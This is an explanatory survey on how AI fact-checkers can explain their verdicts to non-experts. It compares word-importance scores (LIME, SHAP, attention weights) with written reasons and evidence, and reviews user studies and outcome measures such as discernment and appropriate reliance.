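# Explaining AI Outputs to Non-Experts with Word-Importance Scores or Written Reasons and Evidence

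## Two ways of explaining an AI's verdict to a non-expert

An automated fact-checker is an AI system that takes a claim and returns a verdict, such as "true" or "false", sometimes with a score for how certain it is. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make such outputs understandable. Much of their work has looked at the inner workings of models, which interest the engineers who build them. But many people who now read AI verdicts are lay users, who have no training in machine learning or professional fact-checking.

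On the social network X, users can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true and get a public reply, typically within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. In a comparison on 188 posts that it also cites, Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. At those rates, readers cannot treat a verdict as settled and need some way to judge it.

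### One claim, explained twice

An AI system might mark the claim "5G mobile networks spread COVID-19", which circulated in early 2020, as false with 94% certainty. One way to explain the verdict is a word-importance explanation, which shows the claim again with "5G" in dark red, "spread" in a lighter red and "COVID-19" in pale pink. Each colour represents a number, such as 0.41, 0.22 and 0.09, for how much the word pushed the model towards "false". (The numbers in this example are invented.) Methods that assign such numbers to parts of the input are called feature attribution methods. LIME and SHAP are two well-known ones, and some systems use the model's internal attention weights instead.

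The other way is to give reasons. UN News (2020) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had added the 5G theory to its list of myths, explaining that viruses cannot travel on radio waves or mobile networks and that COVID-19 was spreading in many countries without 5G. The British government's guidance page, *5G and coronavirus (COVID-19)*, gave the same two reasons. A system that returns those sentences, usually composed by a language model, offers a written explanation. If it also shows the WHO page, that is an evidence display, which lets the reader check whether the written explanation misreports its source.

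Highlighted words and free-text justifications are the two most common approaches to explanation in AI fact-checking, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The coloured words help explain why the model gave this text its score, while the WHO's sentences explain why the claim is false. Learning that "5G" contributed 0.41 to the score does not tell a reader whether a radio mast can spread a virus. Likewise, the sentence about radio waves does not tell a reader how the model reached its score, since a doctor who had never heard of the AI system could have written it.

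Scores for single words also leave out the relations between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, in which the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Part of the support for the verdict is that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence, which a sentence can state but the three words alone don't show.

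### What people want from an explanation

Designers of explanation methods have mostly relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected to this and surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. The central finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why P happened want to know why it happened rather than some Q they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. They often leave the foil unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the asker expected her to leave it closed, but not if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

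People also explain selectively. Any event has a more or less endless chain of causes, and people pick out one or two, helped by the contrast. In Miller's running example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", while a complete account would have to cover eyes, wings and stingers too. Explanation is also social, in that the explainer fits it to what the other person seems to believe already. People find probabilities and statistical generalisations less satisfying than causes, which is a reason not to offer only "94% certain" as an explanation.

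Someone who asks why the 5G claim is false may have seen something that made it look true, such as a map on which outbreaks and 5G masts overlapped. The WHO's second reason, that the disease was also spreading where there were no masts, directly answers the map. The coloured words don't address it. Miller would class them as causal attribution, which shows what caused an output, and doubts that a lay user could interpret a chain of causes in most AI models, however a designer presented it. But in the terms Miller adopts, the WHO's sentences are a justification of the AI's decision, not quite an explanation of it. A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it.

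This account is based on how people explain things to each other, mostly everyday explanations of particular events, and the idea that it also applies to software is a hypothesis that needs testing. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber dispute the contrastive thesis, since they hold that curiosity alone can prompt a why-question, without the asker having a foil (an alternative outcome) in mind.

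*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) argues that non-experts mostly ask for an explanation when the output differs from what they expected, and that they then want to know whether their own judgement or the system's is more likely to be right. A useful explanation identifies the fact or rule on which the user and the system disagree. One reader of the 5G verdict may not know that countries without 5G had outbreaks, while another may have heard this and distrust the WHO. The same two-sentence explanation could help the first reader and do little for the second.

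A developer needs something different from an explanation than the reader of a fact-check does. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses f(X) for the correct answer for an input X and g(X) for the model's answer, so the model is wrong wherever f(X) ≠ g(X). A developer cares most about where the errors are, in order to eventually change g. The reader of a fact-check wants to know f(X), that is, whether the claim is true, but word-importance scores describe g. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly matches low-level numerical or interactive displays to developers who are debugging, and natural language or "what would have to change" explanations to the people a decision affects.

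Chen and colleagues also prove that, although an explanation computed from the model can improve a person's understanding of g, it cannot improve their understanding of f or of the model's errors unless they bring some relevant intuition to it. Word-importance explanations can therefore help people judge a verdict, but only if they have that intuition. For example, if the darkest colour falls on "the", a reader who knows that the word has no bearing on the claim has a reason to doubt the verdict. Colour on "5G" gives no such help to someone who knows nothing about viruses or radio. A source document is more likely to help because it can bring in information from outside the model.

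Readers may also draw conclusions that a display cannot support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls an explanation "leaky" when reading it correctly depends on details it hides. A reader might conclude from the coloured claim that the system treats every mention of 5G as false, or that deleting "5G" would change the verdict to "true". Scores for one text do not establish either conclusion.

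### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, write that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

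An explanation of the 5G verdict could be convincing without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the system learned from old fact-checks in which nearly every claim containing "5G" was false, and it now marks down any text with that word in it. The sentences about viruses and radio waves would then be true and convincing but unfaithful, because neither topic played any part in the computation. A display that coloured only "5G" would be faithful, but most readers would think the word a poor reason for calling a claim false. They would be right, and they would have learned that the system relies on it.

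How much harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only wants to know whether 5G spreads COVID-19 loses little if the reason given is true and can be checked. The harm comes later, when the same system marks a true report about the price of 5G licences as false and the reader believes, from past experience, that the system weighs evidence.

An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would find the explanations more convincing when the model was correct, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness,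 because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable and argue that researchers should measure it by degrees.

Plausible explanations can mislead people when the verdict is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. A developer who tunes a system until people find its explanations convincing may well get convincing explanations of its mistakes too. Miller, by contrast, allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. That assumes someone already knows which way is positive, but with a disputed claim, the reader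 is still trying to find that out.

### What the experiments measure

Experiments with lay users measure several outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while worsening another. When researchers measure understanding, they usually test how well participants understand the model. They ask participants to predict its output, say how the output would change if the input changed, or identify the most influential feature. A participant could do well on all of these tasks without knowing whether the claim is true.

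Belief change is the difference in how true people rate a claim before and after a correction, or the difference in ratings between people who saw a correction and people who did not. Sharing intention is how willing people say they are to share an item, which may differ from what they do on a real platform.

Experimenters who use only false claims run into a problem with both outcomes. As Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, point out, a person may disbelieve false headlines merely because they disbelieve headlines in general. Their remedy is to show a mixture of true and false items and to compute discernment:

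discernment = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

The formula works for sharing as well as belief. Some researchers use proportions instead of mean ratings. For example, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) subtracts the proportion of false headlines that participants believe, or would share, from the proportion of true ones.

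Suppose that participants rate headlines from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true), and that an AI fact-checker with explanations has this effect:

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| True items | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Discernment | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Discernment has risen by half a point, but participants also believe true headlines less than before. Another system might leave false headlines at 3.0 and raise true ones to 4.5, which gives the same discernment of 1.5 without reducing belief in true headlines. Guay and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the ratings for true and false headlines separately, as well as discernment.

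They also note that the formula gives true and false items equal weight, although true news is far more common. If a person's feed held 90 true items and 10 false ones, the system in the table would move ratings a total of 45 points in the wrong direction (90 × 0.5) and 10 points in the right direction (10 × 1.0). Whether the system helps would depend on how much worse it is to believe a falsehood than to doubt a truth, which no formula can determine.

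The difference score also faces a technical objection. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled raters on a seven-point scale whose ability to tell true from false never changed. When these raters used the whole scale, the difference score was 0.997. When they gave mostly 1s and 7s, it was 2.180. An explanation that only led people to use the ends of the scale more could therefore appear to improve their discernment. Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve, a statistic from signal detection theory that reflects how well the ratings rank true items above false ones. It varied by only 0.019 across the rating patterns they modelled.

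The remaining outcomes concern the AI system itself. Overreliance is following the AI's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the verdict when it is right. Both are behaviors, whereas self-reported trust is an attitude that people state in a questionnaire, and it is only loosely linked to reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a hurried reader may follow an AI fact-checker they do not much trust.

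In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reject agreement with the AI as a measure of an explanation's success because it mixes correct advice with incorrect advice. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false claims. Without explanations, people follow 60 of the 80 correct verdicts and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they agree with the AI 70 times. They also reach the right answer 70 times, by following 60 correct verdicts and rejecting 10 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 68 correct verdicts and 18 wrong ones. Agreement rises to 86, but they still reach only 70 right answers, and overreliance nearly doubles. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Experimenters can detect this only if they include some wrong verdicts.

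Higher trust is an equally doubtful goal, because an explanation that reveals an error ought to lower trust, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes. A reader who sees that the fact-checker reacts to the bare word "5G", for example, should trust it less. *Trust in AI* (2022) recommends calibration, which means that people trust a system as much as it deserves. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), trust is warranted only if changing how trustworthy the system is could, at least in theory, change how much people trust it. If a company replaced its fact-checker with a less accurate one that wrote equally fluent reasons, and users trusted it just as much, their trust would fail this test.

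## How word-importance scores are computed and what non-experts read in them

The colours in a word-importance explanation stand for numbers, which usually come from LIME, SHAP or the model's attention weights. LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. They change the text, record how the score moves and use the results to calculate a number for each word. Attention weights are internal values that the model already computes when it processes the text. The same shade of red can therefore mean different things in different displays, and readers cannot tell from the colour alone which method produced it.

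An invented headline makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a fact-checking model gives every text a score from 0 to 1 for "false" and returns the verdict "false" when the score is above 0.5. Leaving aside its minor words, the headline consists of "secret", "cure" and "study". The model gives these scores to the full headline and to every shortened version of it:

| Words the model receives | Score for "false" |
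|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| secret | 0.40 |
| cure | 0.35 |
| study | 0.15 |
| secret, cure | 0.80 |
| secret, study | 0.35 |
| cure, study | 0.30 |
| secret, cure, study | 0.70 |

The full headline scores 0.70, so the verdict is "false". "Study" lowers the score wherever it appears. "Secret" and "cure" alone add 0.20 and 0.15 to the starting score of 0.20, but together they add 0.60.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but a simple formula may imitate it well enough for texts close to the one in question. For a text, the procedure runs as follows:

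1. Write the text as a row of ones, one for each word. A zero will mean that the word is missing.
2. Make many new versions by deleting words at random, sometimes a few and sometimes most of them.
3. Run the model on each version and record its score.
4. Give each version a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Versions that keep most of the words count for more.
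5. Choose a small number of words to show, and fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded scores from the presence or absence of those words. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors.

The colours represent the formula's coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word raised the score, and a negative one means that the word lowered it.

With three words there are only eight versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. If, to keep the arithmetic simple, all eight count equally, the best-fitting formula is:

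score ≈ 0.15 + 0.3125 (if "secret" is present) + 0.2625 (if "cure" is present) − 0.0625 (if "study" is present)

For the full headline this gives 0.6625 instead of 0.70, and for "secret" and "cure" without "study" it gives 0.725 instead of 0.80. A formula that only adds up single words cannot represent the extra effect of the pair. LIME's distance weights would improve the fit near the full headline and worsen it further away. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text, it may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits and telling the user, since coloured words alone don't show this.

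A 30-word claim has more than a billion shortened versions, so LIME has to work from a sample, such as the 5,000 versions in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' timing examples. As a result, two runs on the same claim and model can produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead counts sampling among several sources of uncertainty that people should not overlook.

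LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In their user experiments, people without machine learning expertise could use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on real-world data.

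That success depended on users already knowing that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Chen and colleagues' proof requires this kind of intuition. The word "secret" in a health headline is harder to judge. It is a poor reason to call a claim false, but false health claims may well use it more often, and readers have no obvious way to decide how much weight it deserves.

### SHAP

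SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces LIME's fitted formula with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the words, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for the headline and a base value, the score it would give without any information about the words. In the example, the base value is 0.20, so SHAP divides 0.50 among the words.

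Imagine the words entering one at a time. Each word gets the change in score that occurs when it enters. The change depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

| Order of entry | secret | cure | study |
|---|---|---|---|
| secret, cure, study | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| secret, study, cure | +0.20 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| cure, secret, study | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
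| cure, study, secret | +0.40 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| study, secret, cure | +0.20 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| study, cure, secret | +0.40 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.308** | **+0.258** | **−0.067** |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same words came before word i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v is the model's score. For "secret", the sets are no words, "cure", "study", and "cure" with "study", which get weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

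φ(secret) = 1/3 (0.40 − 0.20) + 1/6 (0.80 − 0.35) + 1/6 (0.35 − 0.15) + 1/3 (0.70 − 0.30) ≈ 0.308

Before rounding, the three values sum to exactly 0.50, and adding the base value gives the model's score of 0.70. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature scores zero and that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not guarantee that all three are met.

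But the two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that a LIME-style fit with a particular set of weights gives the Shapley values. They call this method Kernel SHAP. For a three-word text, those weights treat the six partial versions equally and force the formula to match the model exactly on the empty text and the full one. That requirement accounts for the whole difference between 0.3125 and 0.308 for "secret". For longer texts, Kernel SHAP can estimate the values from a sample of versions, which keeps the computation manageable.

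SHAP still needs a way to "remove" a word when the model requires a complete input. In principle, it averages the model's output over everything that could fill the gap, given the remaining words. In practice, it often assumes that features are independent, although words in a text depend on one another. Some of the averages may therefore include texts that nobody would write, and filling the gap differently can change the scores for the same headline.

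### What the three numbers leave out

Removing "secret" would lower the score by 0.40, from 0.70 to 0.30, but a reader who sees +0.308 on the word may well think the score would fall by 0.308. Removing "study" would raise it by 0.10, not 0.067. The numbers differ because a Shapley value averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added, and most of those orders don't correspond to any edit the reader has in mind. The values also don't show that "secret" and "cure" have an extra effect when they appear together. A model that added 0.308, 0.258 and −0.067 to 0.20, with no extra effect for the pair, would produce the same three bars.

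The Shapley values also don't show whether the cure exists, because every term in the formula is a difference between two of the model's scores. If the same headline appeared above a report on a drug that works and an advertisement for one that doesn't, a model that receives only the headline would produce the same eight scores for both, so the Shapley values would also be the same. If a large trial confirmed the cure, "secret" would still have a value of +0.308 until someone retrained the model.

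The small negative value for "study" is just as easy to misread. It means that this model gives slightly lower scores for "false" when the word appears, perhaps because true headlines used it more often in the training examples. It does not mean that a study supports the claim or that the system looked for one. An advertiser could lower a false headline's score by adding the word, without adding any evidence.

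### Attention weights

Modern language models are transformers, neural networks that combine information from different parts of a text by means of attention. The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token t it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the keys with a third list, the query, to get a raw score sₜ for each token. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into weights:

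αₜ = exp(sₜ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

This step outputs the average of the values, weighted by α. If the raw scores for "secret", "cure" and "study" were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the weights would be 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, because exponentials are positive and the formula divides each by their total. "Study" gets 0.14 even though it lowers the score for "false". Whether a token raises or lowers the score depends on its value and on what later parts of the network do with it, and the weight shows neither. Because the total is fixed, some word always has the largest weight (or ties for it), even in a text where no word affected the verdict.

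Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give an example from a model that classifies texts as positive or negative. Every method they tried marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and one method based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) showed that the word counted against a positive verdict. The attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike every other method. The model, a transformer, computed several sets of attention weights in parallel units called heads, and these can be combined into one number per word by averaging them or taking the largest.

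### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the late 2010s, researchers often presented attention weights as showing what a model based its output on. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim in *Attention is not Explanation*, using text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence, and these ran through the text both forwards and backwards.

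They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the change in output when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For sentences from film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the average τ between attention and each of the two other measures was between 0.05 and 0.14.

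Jain and Wallace also looked for other sets of attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one film review that the model rated negative, it had put much of its attention on "waste" in the complaint "what a waste of time". They found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a heat map of either set of weights was misleading, because "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible.

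In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that computed them, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible set of weights does not refute the first, because attention could offer one of several explanations.

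Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests gave more mixed results. On two news datasets, a model with equal attention weights did almost as well as one with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964 out of 1 on one of them), so results on those datasets could not show whether learned attention explains anything. They also gave attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately from its neighbours. On long film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent network, which suggests that the network's weights contained information about which words mattered. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to produce a different attention pattern. On hospital records of anaemia patients, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931).

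Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that higher weights predicted a larger effect on the output to some extent, but not reliably enough to be a fail-safe sign of importance. In 2023, the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* still judged that researchers were unlikely to settle the debate soon.

Much of the later evidence was against using raw attention weights on their own. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for attention, gradient and LIME explanations of one simplified transformer and found that gradients and LIME captured more useful information than attention. They analysed a single layer, while full-sized models have many. They also cite Bibal and colleagues, who argue that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends on the task, and that it is more informative about grammar,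 for example. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. Average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the models used the word anyway and 0.012 when they obeyed. The study describes attention as a signal of how a model routes information, which is different from what information it uses.

Both sides of the 2019 debate accepted that attention often ranks words differently from gradients and leave-one-out tests. For a fact-checking display, this matters more than the point they disputed, because readers of the same verdict may see different words in dark red depending on which method the designer chose. A reader who takes the darkest word as the main reason for a "false" verdict also assumes that the word counted toward that verdict, which attention weights do not show.

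### How people read signed and unsigned bars

Three studies from 2026 examined what people do with feature attributions, using tables, curves and credit applications rather than words. In two of them, the researchers chose material meant to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge, which makes it easier to see how people read the display itself. The results may not carry over fully to fact-checks, because readers know what the words mean and often have an opinion about the claim.

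In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked participants to predict an AI model's output, such as which of two quality classes it would assign to a wine. Each case had five attributes, such as alcohol and acidity. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw unsigned bars, which show how much each attribute mattered, or signed bars, which also show the direction of its effect. A heat map in shades of one colour is also unsigned, and attention weights can only be unsigned.

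They first had 20 undergraduates think aloud as they worked. With signed bars, all of them came to add up the evidence on each side, though often roughly. Many looked only at the largest bars unless the case was close, and one chose a label "because Alcohol has a very large red bar". Another simply went by which colour there was more of. With unsigned bars, participants had to supply the direction themselves, and their methods diverged:

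- Some remembered from earlier cases which way each attribute pointed and then added up the bars.
- Some picked out the attributes with the longest bars and recalled cases with similar values.
- Some learned patterns in the bars alone, such as "type 1 if acidity matters more than alcohol", and ignored the attribute values. This is a mistake, because an attribute's importance depends on its value.
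- Some became confused and went back to watching a few attributes that had seemed useful before, as people without explanations did.

An online experiment with 335 people followed. Another 165, about a third of those who took the comprehension check, had failed it, so the results describe only people who already understood the display. Each participant practised on ten cases and then predicted the model's output for 36 more, and did all of this twice. Those in the explanation groups saw explanations for half of the 36 cases. With explanations on screen, participants who had signed bars were significantly more accurate than those who had none, and marginally more accurate than those who had unsigned bars. People who had practised with either kind of bar also did better after the bars were removed, though the significance of the results varied between the three datasets.

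Bin Rawshan and colleagues then inferred each person's probable method from the computer simulation that best matched their answers. About 14% best matched random guessing and are excluded from the figures that follow. With signed bars, everyone else best matched the adding-up method. With unsigned bars, only 37–39% did, depending on the dataset, while 22–35% seemed to ignore the explanation, 18–37% relied on the attributes with the longest bars, and 3–7% used patterns in the bars alone. Adding up was the most accurate method for unsigned bars, and ignoring them was generally the least accurate. These shares are inferences, since nobody asked the online participants how they had decided.

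The advantage of signed bars is less impressive than it looks, because readers can largely reconstruct the model's output by adding up the SHAP values, which sum to the gap between the base value and the model's score. In the headline example, adding 0.308, 0.258 and −0.067 to the base value of 0.20 gives 0.70, which is above 0.5, so the verdict must be "false". A fact-checking display already shows that verdict, and a person could do the arithmetic perfectly without knowing why "secret" affects the model's score or whether it should.

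The shortcuts can also give the wrong verdict. With a base value of 0.50 and bars of +0.30, −0.15, −0.12 and −0.10, the largest bar points to "false", but the score is 0.43 and the verdict is "true". With the same base value and bars of +0.30, −0.10 and −0.10, counting colours gives "true", but the score is 0.60 and the verdict is "false". Even readers who add the bars correctly can get the verdict wrong if the display leaves out the base value. With a base value of 0.20 and two bars of +0.10, both bars point to "false", but the score is only 0.40 and the verdict is "true".

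### Whether more accurate highlights help

Developers often judge attribution methods by how faithfully they reflect what the model computed, assuming that greater faithfulness helps people understand the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying the accuracy of the explanations. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged curves that a simulated AI assigned to Class A or Class B. The class depended on one short stretch of the curve, which contained a peak for A and a valley for B. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere were about as large, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to find the stretch that determined the class.

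Each participant saw highlights that overlapped the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap of highlight with decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
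| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the highlights stop being useful below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. Making a poor attribution method slightly better may therefore not help its users.

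Scores were split around the average of 69.0%. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the rest stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the 200 participants described the colours but no feature of the curve, writing for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". The highlights showed where to look, but participants still had to work out what mattered there. Readers of a coloured headline face the same task when "secret" is highlighted, since the colour does not show whether the model's output depended on the word's meaning, its tone or the words it usually appears with.

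People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, where hardly anyone could name the rule. Their ratings correlated with their actual performance only when the highlights were perfect, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate. If a developer asks users whether a display is understandable, they could therefore say yes even when it is misleading.

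The experiment had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether poor highlights are worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment does not show what people do when an accurate highlight reveals that the model relied on a bad reason. Someone checking a verdict would benefit most from a word-importance explanation in that case.

### Conclusions that the scores do not support

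Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning. They showed them an AI model's score for a credit-limit application, with SHAP bars for features such as the rate of on-time payments. All nine could tell which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also took a negative bar as advice on what to change. One reasoned that if three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and the applicant should increase them. The bars do not show this, because they describe the effect of the current value, not of a different one. From these interviews, Xuan and colleagues developed the idea of a "leaky" explanation, one that people can read correctly only if they know details it hides.

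Giving the participants more information did not reliably correct such mistakes. When they saw the SHAP bars next to two other kinds of explanation, which together contained all the answers, they tended to use the one they found most intuitive for everything. Some took apparent agreement between two charts as proof that they had read the first one correctly. A chatbot that answered questions by producing the appropriate chart did not help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their original reading.

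Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that does tell them. If someone asks a question that the current chart cannot answer, it explains why and then shows a chart that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, 158 saw SHAP bars and the others saw curves of how the score would change as one feature varied. Some had only the chart with a short note, some had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits, and some had the full Navigator. Afterwards, without the chatbot, they answered ten questions about two new applicants. The chart could answer only four of these, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The results for SHAP bars were:

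| | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and a short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People who had only the bars therefore drew an unsupported conclusion, or at least chose a definite answer, on more than 70% of the questions that the bars could not answer. People who had only the curves got even fewer of these questions right, 16.4%, compared with 60.6% for those who also had the Navigator. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants and spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10. They might also have learned to answer "cannot tell" more often in general, but that should have made them do worse on the answerable questions, and they did better.

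Two of the unanswerable questions resemble the misreadings of the coloured 5G claim. One was whether a higher value for a feature would raise or lower the score, and the other was whether a feature was the most important for all applicants.

Participants who learned what the SHAP bars could not show, but did not get another chart, rated the bars as less detailed than people who had seen only the bars and the note. Across both kinds of chart, 77.5% of the questions that participants typed to the chatbot could not be answered from the chart they saw, which suggests that they often wanted the missing information.

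## How written reasons are produced and whether they report what the model did

A word-importance explanation uses only the text the model received. A written explanation can also draw on outside facts, but the system has to find them and turn them into sentences. Either step can introduce errors, and the reader usually sees only the final sentences.

### From a claim to a written reason

Automated fact-checking roughly follows the work of professional fact-checkers, which Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, divide into four steps:

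1. Find a claim worth checking, for example in a post or a live debate. A user who types in a claim does this for the system.
2. Search for documents that bear on the claim.
3. Predict a verdict. A model may first decide whether each document supports or refutes the claim.
4. Write the reasons.

The search is a weak point, because even a well-written explanation won't help if it describes the wrong page about 5G. Systems typically use standard search engines, which rank pages by their relevance to the query and not by whether they can settle the claim. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation in which professional journalists found that one tool classified only 59% of claims accurately and that 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant.

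Early systems produced reasons by extracting key sentences from the documents and showing them unchanged, so a reader of the 5G verdict would see the WHO's own words. These systems can select poor sentences or quote out of context, but they cannot make up a sentence. Summarising the evidence gives smoother text but may misstate the source. Summarisation methods have also tended to rely on an article that a professional had already written about the claim, which limits their use on new claims.

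A language model can also generate a rationale, a text that argues for a verdict the model has already given. For the user experiment in *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues prompted the model with three complete examples and an instruction to refer to the evidence or summarise it. Some systems work without external evidence. *REFLEX* (2025) uses only a single model, partly to avoid errors that such evidence can introduce, but this leaves readers with no source to check.

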